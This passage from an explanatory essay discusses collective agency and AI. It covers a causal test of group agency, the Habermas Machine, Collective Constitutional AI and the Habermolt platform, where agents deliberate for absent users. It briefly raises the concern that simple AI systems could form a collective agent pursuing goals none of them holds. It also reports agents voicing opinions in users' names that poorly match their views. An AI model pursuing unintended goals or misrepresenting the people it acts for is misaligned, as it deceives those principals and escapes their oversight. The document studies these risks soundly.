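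### Predicting a group as one agent

An outsider could also ignore commitments and ask whether treating the group as a single agent predicts what it does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes this test precise by comparing a detailed model of every individual with a simpler model in which the group is one agent with its own goal. The simpler model has to predict the same outcomes as the detailed one, both when nobody interferes and when somebody intervenes, for example by changing the members' incentives.

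One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is a common type of learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses whatever the critic scores most highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at reward, but the researchers prove that, in a one-step version, the pair behaves like a single agent that aims at reward.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country would pollute. The researchers varied how much individual citizens gained from pollution, then tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a prediction that nothing would change.

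| Voting rule | Error with each country as one agent | Error when predicting no change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: citizens pay for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median: the middle proposal wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator: one citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95 per cent under the first rule and 89 per cent under the second, but increased it by 9 per cent under the third. So whether a population behaves like one agent can depend on its voting rule as well as on its members. There may still be a good single-agent description under the third rule that the method failed to find. The simulation also assumes that all citizens choose their best response to everyone else, which real voters often don't.

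The gardening association might pass a test of this kind. If timber prices rose and D decided that the workshop was unaffordable, the vote on that premise would fall to 2 out of 5 and the association would drop the project, much as a careful individual would. But passing doesn't show that anyone has authority to act for the group. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that people might see a market or a school of fish as a collective agent, and neither can authorise a representative. One of their main concerns is that simple AI systems might unintentionally form an agent with goals that none of them has. In that case, people might want to detect the group's goal so that they can stop the group from achieving it.

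### Drafting a statement for a group

Some AI systems help people to produce a collective view instead of looking for one that already exists. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
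2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose which drafts to show.
4. Participants rank those drafts and criticise the winner. The system revises it, and they vote again.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The preference was modest, at a little over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants' views also moved closer together.

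The winning draft is what List calls an aggregate attitude, a summary of the participants' views. It can win without everyone agreeing with it, even if it starts with "We believe". On average, the first drafts gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight, and the revised ones gave them somewhat more. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) calls for a stronger protection, a voting rule that guarantees minorities some influence in every group. That seems right if the result is supposed to be common ground, because even when minorities get fair weight on average, three members of a group can still ignore the other two.

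### Turning public votes into rules for a model

Anthropic trains its Claude AI models to follow a list of written principles called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the public supplied the principles. A sample of 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

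The researchers used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups, and kept those that scored above about 0.72. If 95 per cent of one group agreed with a statement but only half of the other did, it would score 0.475 and fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but it was stricter than that because either group could block a statement.

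Huang and colleagues, not the public, set this threshold, so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements, so nobody had voted on the exact wording of some of the final principles. Scoring statements one at a time also doesn't guarantee that the chosen principles are consistent with each other. A high threshold alone could guarantee this, but a group deciding 95 connected questions might need almost 99 per cent support for each answer.

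The result is therefore also an aggregate attitude. It doesn't show that "the American public" has adopted a constitution, because the participants had no procedure for acting as a body and no authority to decide for other Americans. The model trained on the resulting constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its principles, and in early 2025 *C3AI* still described this question as uninvestigated.

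Other companies have run similar exercises. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to help shape AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, argue that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encourage other forms of participation that might come from outside the technology industry.

### Agents that deliberate for absent people

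The Habermas Machine needs people to write opinions and criticise drafts. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public platform where AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. It can then join deliberations by itself, give an opinion in the user's name, propose group statements and rank other agents' statements. By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations and collected 2,404 opinions.

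The agents don't seem to represent their users' individual views very well. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 when agents wrote them unaided and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unaided opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, but it suggests that agents may be filling gaps with text a language model would produce anyway.

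Users can correct their agents at any time, yet only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but some may not have known what their agents had said. When an agent adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking until that participant's agent moves it. A user can therefore count as having ranked a statement that neither she nor her agent has read.

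Low and colleagues also found that the winning statements gave little guidance. Two AI judges rated how easily someone could act on them, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave averages of 2.2 and 1.5. A single prompt asking a model to be specific raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated these more specific statements as much less representative of the participants, while the other rated them as only slightly less so. If a statement is vague enough for everyone to accept, an AI system may learn from it that the association "values shared facilities", but not whether to buy the timber.

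### Does endorsing a draft commit anyone?

Suppose the 30 gardeners use a system like the Habermas Machine, and it drafts the statement "We support a workshop if it costs no member more than 50 pounds." If all the gardeners agreed with the statement and their agreement became common knowledge, it would express a common attitude. That attitude would be a corporate one only if the association adopted the statement under its own rules. Tessler and colleagues regard the machine's drafts as proposals for people to approve or reject.

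Even a unanimous rating might not create a joint commitment. Participants in the Habermas Machine study didn't interact directly, and a participant in such a process needn't know who holds which view. On Gilbert's account, someone who ranks a draft in private hasn't expressed readiness to the others to be bound by it. The system could come closer to establishing a joint commitment by asking, "Do you accept this, together with the other members, as the association's position?" and then showing everyone the answers. On Bratman's account, it would still need to find out whether the members intended to build the workshop together, since people can accept a position without planning to act on it.

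Delegating to an agent is harder to classify. Jane let Tom commit them both to a destination, but a Habermolt user may have meant only to let her agent report her opinions. The user's silence afterwards counts as agreement only if she and the others understand it that way.

Some people may not want an AI system involved at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study didn't test AI output, however. If the association made such a process binding without asking its members first, it might increase the number who never agreed to how it makes decisions.
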